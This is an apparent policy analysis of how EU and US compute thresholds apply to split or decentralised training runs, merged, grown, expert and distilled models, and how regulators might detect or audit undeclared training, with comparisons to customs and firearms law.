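In the first of two proposed detection stages, the cloud company compares each job's total operations, speed and internal network bandwidth with fixed cut-offs. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the cut-off for total operations at about a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a split run can be caught and added together. A customer can't do much to hide training at this stage, because adding fake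 activity doesn't remove the operations that training needs.

In the second stage, the system adds up each customer's possible training jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, somebody inspects the customer.

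Suppose a developer rents 2,048 H100s in Ireland from one cloud company and 2,048 in Texas from another, and trains the 100-billion-parameter model on all 18 trillion tokens. Each cloud company records 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold. A central body that received both reports could see that the same customer had two large jobs exchanging data, and could add them to get 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Without shared reports, only the developer could calculate the total.

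### A customer's total is not a model's total

The system adds up all the compute a customer uses, whereas the laws count compute separately for each model. If a company trains four unrelated models in a row, each with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the system adds them to 1.2 × 10^25 and flags the company, although every model is far below the EU threshold. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms like this because they would rather have a few companies inspected unnecessarily than miss a dangerous model. A flag would give the regulator a reason to ask for training records, but it could not establish any model's legal total.

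The system can instead undercount compute when a model's training passes from one company to another. If company A publishes a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and company B continues training it, the system won't add their jobs together, because A and B are separate customers. Yet under the EU rules, B must include A's compute if B becomes a provider. To apply that rule, regulators need to know that B started from A's model, and cloud bills don't show this.

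The result also depends on how well cloud companies know their customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them to check the identity of customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. That kind of rule applies to each cloud company separately, so the Irish and Texan jobs would not be added together. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could also cover a customer's corporate structure and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering. These checks would help a regulator connect accounts held by two subsidiaries of the same company, but not connect A with B if they are independent.

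### How strong the evidence for detection is

Seferis and Fist reason through the possible cases, but they have not run the system on real cloud records and give no error rates. They say that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so researchers would need better data to test even the first stage.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a parallel run can train almost independently and exchange very little data, and that smaller parts would make detection harder still. They considered such a run unlikely at the frontier, partly because the decentralised experiments they cite had used only four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since weakened that part of their argument by showing that a model 72 times that size can train over the internet. However, it is still far from the frontier, and its participants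 exchanged updates after every round, which is one of the patterns Seferis and Fist would look for.

The method also fails if an important cloud company or country refuses to share reports. It covers only rented machines, so a regulator needs another way to find hardware in a developer's own data centres.

### A draft agreement that counts hardware

In 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until developers could build it safely. The agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would then monitor how each cluster was used.

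This limit applies to a cluster's speed, whatever the owner uses it for. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so no cluster below the limit could train a very large model alone, but there is a risk that many of them could train one together.

The draft's wording already covers that, because it defines a cluster to include chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Covenant-72B's 160 or so chips would have counted as one cluster, and so would the Pluralis network. *Agora* reports a speed of about 170,000 tokens per second and 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of pooled capacity. These figures imply a capacity of about 4.0 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly 2.6 times MIRI's limit, mostly from consumer machines.

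Enforcement is harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny any connection with a larger operation. The hardware would look legal by itself, so inspectors would have to prove that it was working with many other sites they might not have found.

MIRI has therefore added a second limit. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because it has to hold the model during training. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware.

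That estimate is uncertain because it comes from a simulation that extends published experimental results to sizes nobody has tried. A government that badly wanted such a model might also be willing to pay double. The parties to the agreement would therefore have to find most of the world's AI chips at the start, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections at short notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that advances in distributed training could let developers train frontier-scale models without large data centres. It recommends similar safeguards, along with chip tracking and forensic accounting.

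### Checking a declared total

No EU or US threshold depends on a treaty of this kind. Regulators have a more immediate problem, which is checking whether a number in a company's report is right. Erben and colleagues review several ways to do this.

The easiest check is to ask the company for two estimates of training compute, one based on the chips used and one based on the model's parameters and training tokens. The regulator could make a third from the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. This would expose a company that reported 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.08 × 10^25, but not one that reported 9.0 × 10^24, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The company also supplies most of the data, so it could make all the estimates agree by falsifying the data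 carefully.

Cloud records are more independent. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, but some of that time may have gone to experiments or to running finished models. Even when all of it went to training, the chips' peak capacity is a poor estimate of the computation used. By *Agora*'s figures, the chips that trained Pluralis-8B could have performed about 1.2 × 10^23 operations at full speed, which is above the EU's lower threshold. The short formula gives 2.6 × 10^22, well below it. The cloud company's figure is an upper bound, and the regulator still needs the developer's records to find the real total.

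Jurisdiction is another obstacle for the EU, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. An honest company close to the threshold might welcome that, but a dishonest one could avoid scrutiny by not requesting the records.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared training, regulators first need to know who has enough chips. They could combine the identity checks described above with a map of large clusters. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Regulators could also require chip sellers to report large sales, or look for data centres in satellite images and energy data. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive methods for companies that regulators already suspect of persistent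 fraud.

A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute usually do better, and investigate if the declared total looked much too low. This is weak evidence by itself, because a developer could also get high scores with less compute by using better data or methods, or by distilling a larger model.

Employees may be the best source because they know about training that never appears in a report. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Those protections would matter even more for a split run, because any one outside supplier knows very little about it.

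### Checkpoints as evidence

Erben and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Shavit for chips that log their own activity. Regulators would regularly inspect the logs and track the chips through the supply chain. This system could catch false totals and undeclared runs. But the technology isn't available yet, and chipmakers and governments around the world would have to cooperate.

The checkpoints that developers already save are another useful record. If a developer also keeps the data, code and settings used between two checkpoints, an auditor can load the first, repeat only that part of the training and see whether the result matches the second.

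Suppose the developer of the example model reports training on 15 trillion tokens but actually used 18 trillion. It saved a checkpoint every 100 billion reported tokens, which gives 150 intervals of 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP each, and 15 of these contain more training than the record shows. If an auditor picks 20 intervals at random, the chance of including at least one of those 15 is about 90%. Rerunning all 20 takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13% of the declared total. At Heim and Koessler's price, that is about $840,000 of chip time, which is a lot for a routine check but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The auditor could reduce the cost by starting with intervals in which the weights changed unusually.

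Repeating the work exactly is difficult because thousands of chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Google has made some progress on this to find faulty hardware. Its engineers immediately repeat any training step that looks suspicious and compare the intermediate results from each chip, according to *Gemini 2.5*. An outside auditor would have a harder job and need similar machines, the developer's code and its training data. Companies would probably want the audit done in their own data centres.

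The record also has to start from the model's random initial weights. If the first checkpoint comes from a model that was already trained, the auditor can verify everything after it and still miss most of the compute. A complete audit of company B's model would need company A's checkpoints as well as B's. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B, which gives later developers part of such a record, but A may have released only the final weights.

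Even a complete chain of checkpoints leaves out some compute that the EU counts. It doesn't show how many practice problems a model wrote before the developer chose the best ones, or any branch of training that the developer deleted. The auditor also needs chip logs to count that compute.

### Whether decentralised training defeats thresholds

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, argues that developers could divide 10^26 operations in so many ways that governments could no longer track them. If cloud companies have to identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of computing, anyone who reads the rule can see how much they can use without being identified. The article says that leading AI companies are unlikely to do this and that some other actor is the greater concern. It also says that training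 on millions of home computers is unlikely.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told Transformer that fears of developers evading oversight by splitting training runs are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments can track what these companies buy, and the cloud firms among them know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. If the firms shared that information, a customer would find it hard to hide a large run by dividing it. Secret data centres would also need long fibre connections, and people would notice the construction.

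This reply is convincing for the largest models, but less so for the EU's threshold. In the running example, 4,096 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 71 days. Those chips are about 0.03% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Many more than a dozen organisations could own or rent that many. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more developers, and monitoring a few of the largest will catch a smaller share of them.

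Hyperdimensional's objection is therefore mainly about enforcement. Splitting a run doesn't change the number a developer has to report, and most developers large enough to pass a threshold have customers, investors and employees who would make a false report risky, so thresholds can still work for them. A rule meant to stop a determined and secretive developer needs much more, including shared cloud records and some way to track chips.

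Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. Much of the work is generating answers, and the machines that do this need to communicate less than machines doing pre-training. In INTELLECT-2, a public run that continued training an existing 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 machines generated answers. These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. A regulator that looked only at the machines updating the weights would see about a fifth of the new compute. The EU would probably count the compute used for both tasks, while California's law is less clear.

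## Models assembled from the weights or outputs of other models

Participants in a decentralised run such as Covenant-72B combine their copies of the model every few dozen steps. A developer who merges models may train the copies separately for weeks and average them once, at the end. This resembles a single run, but each copy is by then a usable model with its own training record, so a counting rule has to specify how to combine the records.

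Developers also average several checkpoints from one run, which often gives slightly better results than the last checkpoint alone. They copy a small model's weights into part of a larger network and continue training, or train separate networks on different subjects and join them with a router, a component that picks which networks handle each text. In distillation, they train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

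### One merged model, three totals

Suppose a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and saves a checkpoint. It then trains one copy of the checkpoint on 2.5 trillion tokens of code and a second copy on 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific text, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and averages the two sets of weights. Averaging can work here because both copies started from the same checkpoint. Networks trained separately from random weights store what they learn in different places, so a plain average of their weights is usually useless.

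| Counting method | Calculation (× 10^24) | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the longest single lineage | 6.0 + 1.5 | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Count each operation once | 6.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Add both lineages in full | 7.5 + 7.5 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The developer's chips performed 9.0 × 10^24 operations. Counting only one lineage omits the other branch, which contributes half of the average. Adding both lineages counts the shared checkpoint twice and makes the total 67% too high, more than twice the 30% margin that the Commission allows for estimates.

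If the developer merges three such branches, the totals become 7.5 × 10^24, 1.05 × 10^25 and 2.25 × 10^25. Under the rule that counts only the longest lineage, the total stays at 7.5 × 10^24 however many branches there are, so a developer could train dozens of branches side by side and merge them all without reaching the threshold.

Adding lineages in full gives absurd totals for routine work. If a developer averages the checkpoints after 13, 14 and 15 trillion tokens of one run, their totals add up to 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, although the whole run took 9.0 × 10^24. The error grows quickly with repeated averaging. If two participants start from random weights and average their copies after each of ten equal rounds, they do 20 rounds of computing in total, but adding both histories in full at every merge would give 2,046 rounds. Only counting each operation once gives a merged model the same total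 as an ordinary parallel run that did the same work.

### What the guidelines cover

The European Commission's guidelines cover merging in one sentence. If a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or starts from existing weights, the cumulative total should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

This rules out following the longest lineage, because the developer combined the weights of both branches. It also fits a total of 9.0 × 10^24 better than 1.5 × 10^25, since the developer used only 9.0 × 10^24 operations to train those weights. The chip formula, which the Commission accepts for estimating the same quantity, supports this reading because it can only give 9.0 × 10^24 when applied to the developer's records.

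But the guidelines contain no explicit instruction to subtract shared training compute. A provider that added the totals for each branch would get 1.5 × 10^25 and notify the Commission unnecessarily. This mistake is easier to make when the branches come from different companies and neither company mentions the common checkpoint in its documentation.

The sentence also doesn't adjust for how much each model contributes. If a developer combines 99% of one model's weights with 1% of another's, all the training compute for both seems to count. A discount would be hard to calculate, because a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model does.

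The rule is less clear for the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because the sentence applies only to the cumulative total used to assess systemic risk. An ordinary model's total includes the compute that directly contributed to updating its weights. Suppose two branches share a checkpoint of 4 × 10^22 FLOP and each adds another 4 × 10^22. Counting all the updates behind the merged weights gives 1.2 × 10^23, while starting the count at the merged file gives almost zero. The first figure makes more sense, because averaging the weights involves no further training.

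The US state laws don't mention merging. If one developer did all the training at ten times the scale, the laws' counting clause would most naturally include the original run and both branches, for a total of 9.0 × 10^25 operations. A third branch would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, above the threshold.

### When somebody else does the merging

Suppose company A publishes the 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP checkpoint, and two independent companies each continue training it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each adds compute equal to 42% of A's, so each becomes the provider of its own model, with a total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A fourth company downloads both models and averages them. If each operation is counted once, the merged model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

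The fourth company performed only a few hundred billion operations, so its own compute is far below the one-third criterion. It could instead treat one of the models as the original and the other as the modification. If the modification includes only the second company's branch, it amounts to 29% of the original's compute, still below a third. If it includes all the compute that went into the second model, the share is 100%, and the fourth company becomes a provider.

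The guidelines do not specify which of these calculations applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which suggests that a company that merges two downloaded models on one computer should not become a provider. But then nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the merged model based on compute alone, and the Commission would have to rely on its test of significant change.

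### Growing a large model from a small one

Suppose a developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It then copies the weights into part of a 100-billion-parameter network and trains that network on 12 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The training behind existing weights counts, so the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although the second run alone would be well below it.

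This method can also reduce the compute the developer needs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe an experiment in which models grown from a smaller one performed as well as models trained from scratch, using about half the compute. Training the small model took 1% of the total. Across the experiments they reviewed, the savings ranged from 20% to 76%.

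A model that would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might therefore take 8.0 × 10^24, and a complete count would correctly put it below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering that threshold for grown models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. That would treat growth differently from every other improvement in training, since a developer who saved the same amount with better data would still face the 10^25 threshold. The savings also vary so much between methods, and were measured on such small models, that any single adjustment would be arbitrary. Lowering the threshold for everyone as methods improve would be simpler.

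### Experts trained separately

A developer can also keep networks separate and combine their predictions instead of averaging their weights. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, briefly trained one small network as a seed, sorted a large body of web text into clusters, and gave each cluster to a copy of the seed. The copies, called experts, then trained without exchanging anything. When the finished model processes a text, a router picks up to four experts whose clusters best match the text and averages their predictions.

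A model made of two experts reached a prediction error of 1.76 nats per byte (lower is better) with about 150 hours of GPU time. Single networks of about the same total size, 8.4 million parameters, reached between 2.00 and 2.11. The result is narrow because the models were tiny and both sides used an unusual training method, which tries small random changes to the weights and measures whether the predictions improve, without ever working backward through the main network.

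The short formula for training compute, 6 × P × D, also undercounts this method. The main experiments used 128 forward passes over each batch for every update. Each pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the passes together take about 256 instead of the usual six, and the formula would give a total more than 40 times too low. A provider that trained this way would have to count the forward passes or use chip records.

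When experts are trained separately, it can be unclear whether they count as one model or several. Suppose a developer trains a seed model with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains eight experts from it with 1.2 × 10^24 each. The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP if the experts count as one model, but only 2.2 × 10^24 each, including the seed's training, if they count as eight models behind a router. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which can contain several models and other software, so a provider could argue that it has built a system out of eight small models.

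The lifecycle rule would defeat that argument if the seed came from the large pre-training run, but it is less useful if the seed came from only a short preliminary run, as in the experiment. The Commission could still argue that the provider integrated the experts' weights into a single model and offers only the combination. This claim seems right when the router averages several experts' predictions for every text, but it is harder to defend when each expert is also a separate product.

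Counting every expert can also make a model look more capable than it is. Chaubard and colleagues trained one version with 256 small experts and another, of similar total size, with eight. The 256-expert version took about 60 times as much compute but reduced the error only from 1.71 to 1.68. Its main advantage was that it processed text about nine times as fast.

The detection method that Seferis and Fist propose could also miss experts trained at the same time in different accounts, because the experts exchange no data until the developer combines them.

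### Tracing every computation that mattered

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that calls for hard caps on AI computing, gives a general definition that covers all these methods. It counts the earlier computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. Together, these computations form what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. The graph includes the model's training and the preparation of its data, and if another model produced some of that data, that model's training too. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think that it made no difference.

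The graph is a set, so a computation that influenced the output by two routes is still in it only once. For the merged model, with C for compute and A and B for the full lineages of the two branches:

C(A ∪ B) = C(A) + C(B) − C(A ∩ B) = 7.5 + 7.5 − 6.0 = 9.0 (× 10^24 FLOP)

A ∪ B means everything in either lineage, and A ∩ B means the part they share. The same calculation works for averaged checkpoints, grown models and joined experts.

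Deciding where the graph ends is much harder. A model trained on web pages learns from text that people wrote with chatbots, so the training of those chatbots could have changed the new model's output. Those chatbots learned partly from text that earlier models had helped to write. Search engines influenced which sources the writers read, and spelling checkers changed the writers' words. Applied strictly, the definition would assign every new language model a share of most earlier AI computing, and nobody could calculate the total.

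Aguirre stops the tracing where "a human has provided a significant change to the input", but he doesn't define "significant". An editor who rewrites a chatbot's draft would presumably stop the tracing, but it is less clear whether one who fixes two commas or picks the best of ten drafts would.

He does apply the idea to discarded trials, so models that developers train and then reject by human judgement don't count. Suppose a developer trains three branches of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP from the shared checkpoint and merges the best two. If a manager chooses them from the test scores, the total is 9.0 × 10^24. If a program makes the same choice, the rejected branch also counts, because it could have changed the result and no human intervened. The total is then 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer could stay below the threshold by having a person approve the program's choice.

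In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a clearer boundary that includes everything the developer did or paid for to produce the model, such as discarded branches and teacher models, and excludes open resources it obtained for free. They argue that records for open models and data are often unreliable, and that anyone can use those resources.

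Under this rule, all three branches would count, whoever or whatever made the choice. But if the shared checkpoint was another company's free model, its 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP would not count, and the merged model from the first example would total 3.0 × 10^24, compared with 9.0 × 10^24 under the EU count. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the developer itself released shortly beforehand, for instance within six months, so that it cannot publish its own half-finished model and then exclude that model's compute. They also treat companies with a formal partnership as one developer. Independent companies could still take turns, each starting from the open weights that the last one published.

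### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation is the hardest case because the teacher's training can strongly influence the student even when none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. The student may learn from text the teacher generated. It may also learn from the teacher's logits, the scores used to calculate the probability of every possible next token. Logits carry more information than the correct token alone.

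Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, identifies three amounts of compute: that used to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the logits. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, using logits from the 300-billion-parameter model that took 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Work | Compute | Running total |
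|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher over the student's data | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.008 × 10^26 |

The student model is well below the EU threshold if only its own training compute is counted. Adding the compute used to generate the logits puts it just above that threshold, and adding the teacher's training compute puts it above the US threshold as well.

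Epoch AI says that current policies typically count only the student's training run. The EU count is probably broader. The annex to the guidelines excludes the compute used to *train* the teacher (the "parent model"), but not the compute used to run it. The annex doesn't mention logits, but producing them takes forward passes that contribute to the student's capabilities, as generating private synthetic data does. The better estimate for this student is therefore 1.08 × 10^25.

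The developer could avoid that result by having the teacher model generate 500 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens and not using logits. Running the teacher would then take only 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How much the EU count misses

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who saw only DistilBERT's training compute would expect a much weaker model.

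Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. This estimate is less well supported than it appears, because much of their evidence for distillation is that students can be up to about ten times smaller than their teachers, which does not mean that they are as capable. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Their stronger evidence for a tenfold saving comes from reinforcement learning, where a program with expert teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

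They also describe how a developer could deliberately avoid the rules by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student below the threshold. They call the hidden teacher an "incognito" model. They suggest that a law could either cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

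The EU guidelines may cover a teacher model even if its developer keeps it secret. They count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Producing a commercial student could fit that description, and the company would then have systemic-risk duties for the teacher even if the student's own compute total was low.

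### Reasons to leave the teacher out

According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the training of teacher models. The final annex excludes it without explanation, though there are several good reasons to do so.

Public web pages contain text from many chatbots. If a teacher model's training compute counted toward every model trained on its outputs, almost every new language model's total could include the compute of the largest ones. The Commission's reason for excluding the compute spent generating public synthetic data applies even more strongly to the compute spent training the models that generated it.

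A student's developer may also know the teacher's name but not its compute, since many companies keep that figure secret. The EU's template for the public summary of training data requires providers to identify models that generated their synthetic data, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission could then ask the teacher's provider for the compute figure, which the student's developer usually can't do. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates and add a separate threshold for cost, because a developer that pays for access to a teacher at least has a record of what it spent.

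One teacher can also have several students, as when Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train two smaller ones, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the developer of the 300-billion-parameter teacher also distils a one-billion-parameter model for phones, using 1 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP and running the teacher takes 6.0 × 10^23. If the teacher's training counted in full, the phone model's total would be above 9.0 × 10^25, nearly as high as that of a much more capable student. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would not solve this, because a developer could reduce each share by training more students.

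Counting all of the teacher's training therefore overstates what small students can do, but leaving it out ignores the reason large students are so good. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy works better as a reason to test the student than as a way to classify it automatically. New York repealed a similar clause, but in the EU the Commission could still designate a capable student.

### A provider's own distilled versions

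The exclusion seems to conflict with the lifecycle rule, under which a provider's later work on a model counts as part of that same model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. If a provider distils its own teacher model, trained with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the student could be a version of a model that already has systemic risk, or a separate model with a much lower compute total.

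The law firm Orrick says that further development by the original provider is "never a new model", and Freshfields likewise describes the model as the same throughout its development. DLA Piper goes further, saying that the compute used for the original must be taken into account for distilled versions and for quantised ones (which store each weight in fewer bits). It does not limit this to versions made by the original provider.

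The two rules are consistent if the provider decides which model the student belongs to before adding up the compute. Which model it belongs to depends on whether the student has its own large pre-training run, which the guidelines define as foundational training on a lot of data to build general capabilities. Suppose the provider removes most of the teacher's layers and trains what remains on 500 billion tokens to recover its abilities. The resulting student has no large pre-training run of its own, so its lifecycle must have begun with the teacher's run. It is therefore the same model as the teacher, and the 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward its total.

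If the provider instead trains a student from random weights on 15 trillion tokens, that is a large pre-training run. The student is most plausibly a new model, and the exclusion for parent models applies. Its total is 1.08 × 10^25 if it trains on the teacher's logits, or 2.1 × 10^24 if the teacher only wrote some of the text. The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), stated that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final text dropped that statement, so a provider relying on this reading should check with the AI Office.

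The annex excludes the parent model's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would let a provider use a model as its own teacher for a short final stage (self-distillation) and then remove the pre-training run from the total. The Commission can't have intended that, because the annex also requires providers to include any compute that directly updates the model's weights. The phrase makes sense if it means only that self-distillation doesn't add the same pre-training a second time.

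On this reading, Orrick's "never" is too strong for a student model with its own large pre-training run. DLA Piper is right about quantised models, which keep the original's weights, and about small distilled versions that the original provider makes. But an independent company that trains a student from random weights doesn't inherit the teacher's training compute. It has to count its own training compute and, unless the teacher's outputs were public, the compute used to generate them.

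## Rules for unfinished and divided goods, and why a checkpoint differs

Long before AI, customs officials, gun regulators and banks had to decide when an unfinished thing counts as finished and when several pieces count as one. Legislators who want to close the gaps in compute thresholds may borrow from these older rules. The test case is the 100-billion-parameter checkpoint trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 90% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

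### Customs law: essential character

A tariff lists goods under numbered headings, and the heading determines the duty. An importer could try to get a lower rate by leaving a part off a product or shipping it in pieces. General Rule of Interpretation 2(a), part of the classification system that most countries use, covers both cases. In the text that Bangladesh Customs publishes, a heading that names an article also covers an incomplete or unfinished version if, "as presented", it has "the essential character of the complete or finished article". The heading also covers a complete article, or one the rule treats as complete, that the importer presents unassembled or disassembled.

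The rule doesn't define essential character, so officials decide case by case. In 2000, US Customs considered the bottom half of a suitcase. The half did not fit the terms of the luggage heading by itself, according to the copy of the ruling on Base, so officials had to test it under Rule 2(a). Another copy, TariffLens' *HQ 963486* (2000), has a tariff number at the top from a heading for miscellaneous textile articles, rather than the luggage heading.

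American courts used other tests under earlier tariffs, such as whether the parts would make "a substantially complete article" when assembled. *Daisy-Heddon v. United States* (Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, 1979) recounts that bunk beds imported without their side rails failed this test. In *Finn Bros. v. United States* (1972), the same court classified carved ivory roses as jewellery by asking whether they were already "dedicated to and commercially fit only for" use as one particular article. An unfinished belt passed a similar test in *Swank, Inc. v. United States* (CounselStack) because the work already done had ruled out its other possible uses.

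Whether a checkpoint has the essential character of a finished model depends on how the finished article is defined. If it is a general-purpose language model, the checkpoint qualifies, but so would much earlier ones trained with far less compute than the threshold, since a model can write and answer questions long before its developer stops training it. If it is a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, no checkpoint below the threshold qualifies, because it lacks the one feature that defines the article. Nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP, so there is no intermediate stage at which a checkpoint is recognizably an unfinished version of a model above the threshold.

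The test from *Finn Bros.* gives a clearer answer. The checkpoint can still become a coding model, a science model or a chatbot, so it is not dedicated to any one of them. But this answer is not useful for applying the thresholds, because the test makes a model easier to classify as its developer specialises it, and the thresholds cover general-purpose models.

The part of Rule 2(a) about unassembled goods is more helpful. Suppose the developer of the eight separately trained experts, which took 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP in total, offers them and their router as nine files with instructions for joining them. Under a rule like 2(a), the nine files would count as one unassembled model, so the developer could not avoid the threshold by leaving the customer to join them.

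That works only if the developer offers the files together. Rule 2(a) applies to goods as the importer presents them, or "as entered" in the American version. In TariffLens' *HQ 083222* (1989), US Customs accepted that an importer could, within limits, sort an unassembled shipment into groups in a foreign-trade zone, an area with special customs treatment, and claim a customs status for the components as individual parts. A developer who released one expert a month could likewise argue that it had never presented a whole model. A compute rule would need to set a maximum time between releases that count together.

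Importers sometimes want the pieces to count as one article. In *ABB, Inc. v. United States* (Court of International Trade, 2004), ABB had declared three submarine cables separately and owed 3.5% duty on two of them. It then argued that all three were parts of a single unassembled article, which would have been duty-free. AI developers can have similar reasons to combine pieces, since a model that counts as an older one may get the EU's later compliance deadline.

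### Firearms law: how much work remains

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people who make or sell firearms commercially to hold licences, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies sold kits of parts that buyers could finish at home, and claimed that the kits were not firearms. Police and other agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 guns without serial numbers, known as ghost guns, in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that covered some kits and some unfinished frames, the part that houses a gun's firing mechanism. The Supreme Court voted seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) to reject a claim that the Act could never cover such products.

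The Act defines a firearm as a weapon that will, is designed to, or "may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. The Court read this to require that the object already be a weapon and that it meet one of those three conditions. To decide whether a kit is readily convertible, ATF considers how easy the kit is to finish, the time, expertise and equipment needed, and whether any missing parts are available.

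For the word "weapon", the Court relied partly on ordinary speech. People name man-made things by their intended function, so an author can call her unfinished manuscript a novel and someone can call a flat-packed box a table. To decide what "readily" means, the Court used the starter gun, which fires blanks at races. The Act expressly lists it as a weapon, and a person with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour to fire bullets. A kit called "Buy Build Shoot" took an ATF tester 21 minutes to build, so it also qualified.

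The same factors can be applied to the checkpoint, taking 10^25 FLOP as the point of completion.

| Factor | "Buy Build Shoot" kit | Checkpoint at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes | About 7 days on 4,096 H100s, or 10 years on eight |
| Expertise | None beyond online videos | Engineers who can run large training jobs |
| Equipment | Common tools | A large cluster, owned or rented |
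| What is missing | Nothing | About 1.7 trillion tokens of data and $700,000 of chip time |

The chip cost is based on Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. An ordinary person could not readily complete this checkpoint, but a company with a cluster could do it in a week. The gun test is based on a novice with household tools, because novices buy the kits. A compute rule would have to be based on a different kind of builder, and most checkpoints would meet the test if that builder were a well-funded AI company.

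The percentage is also a poor measure of the work remaining. For a model at 90% of the US threshold, the last 10% is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $7 million of chip time. For a model at 90% of a threshold one-tenth as high, the last 10% takes a tenth as much compute.

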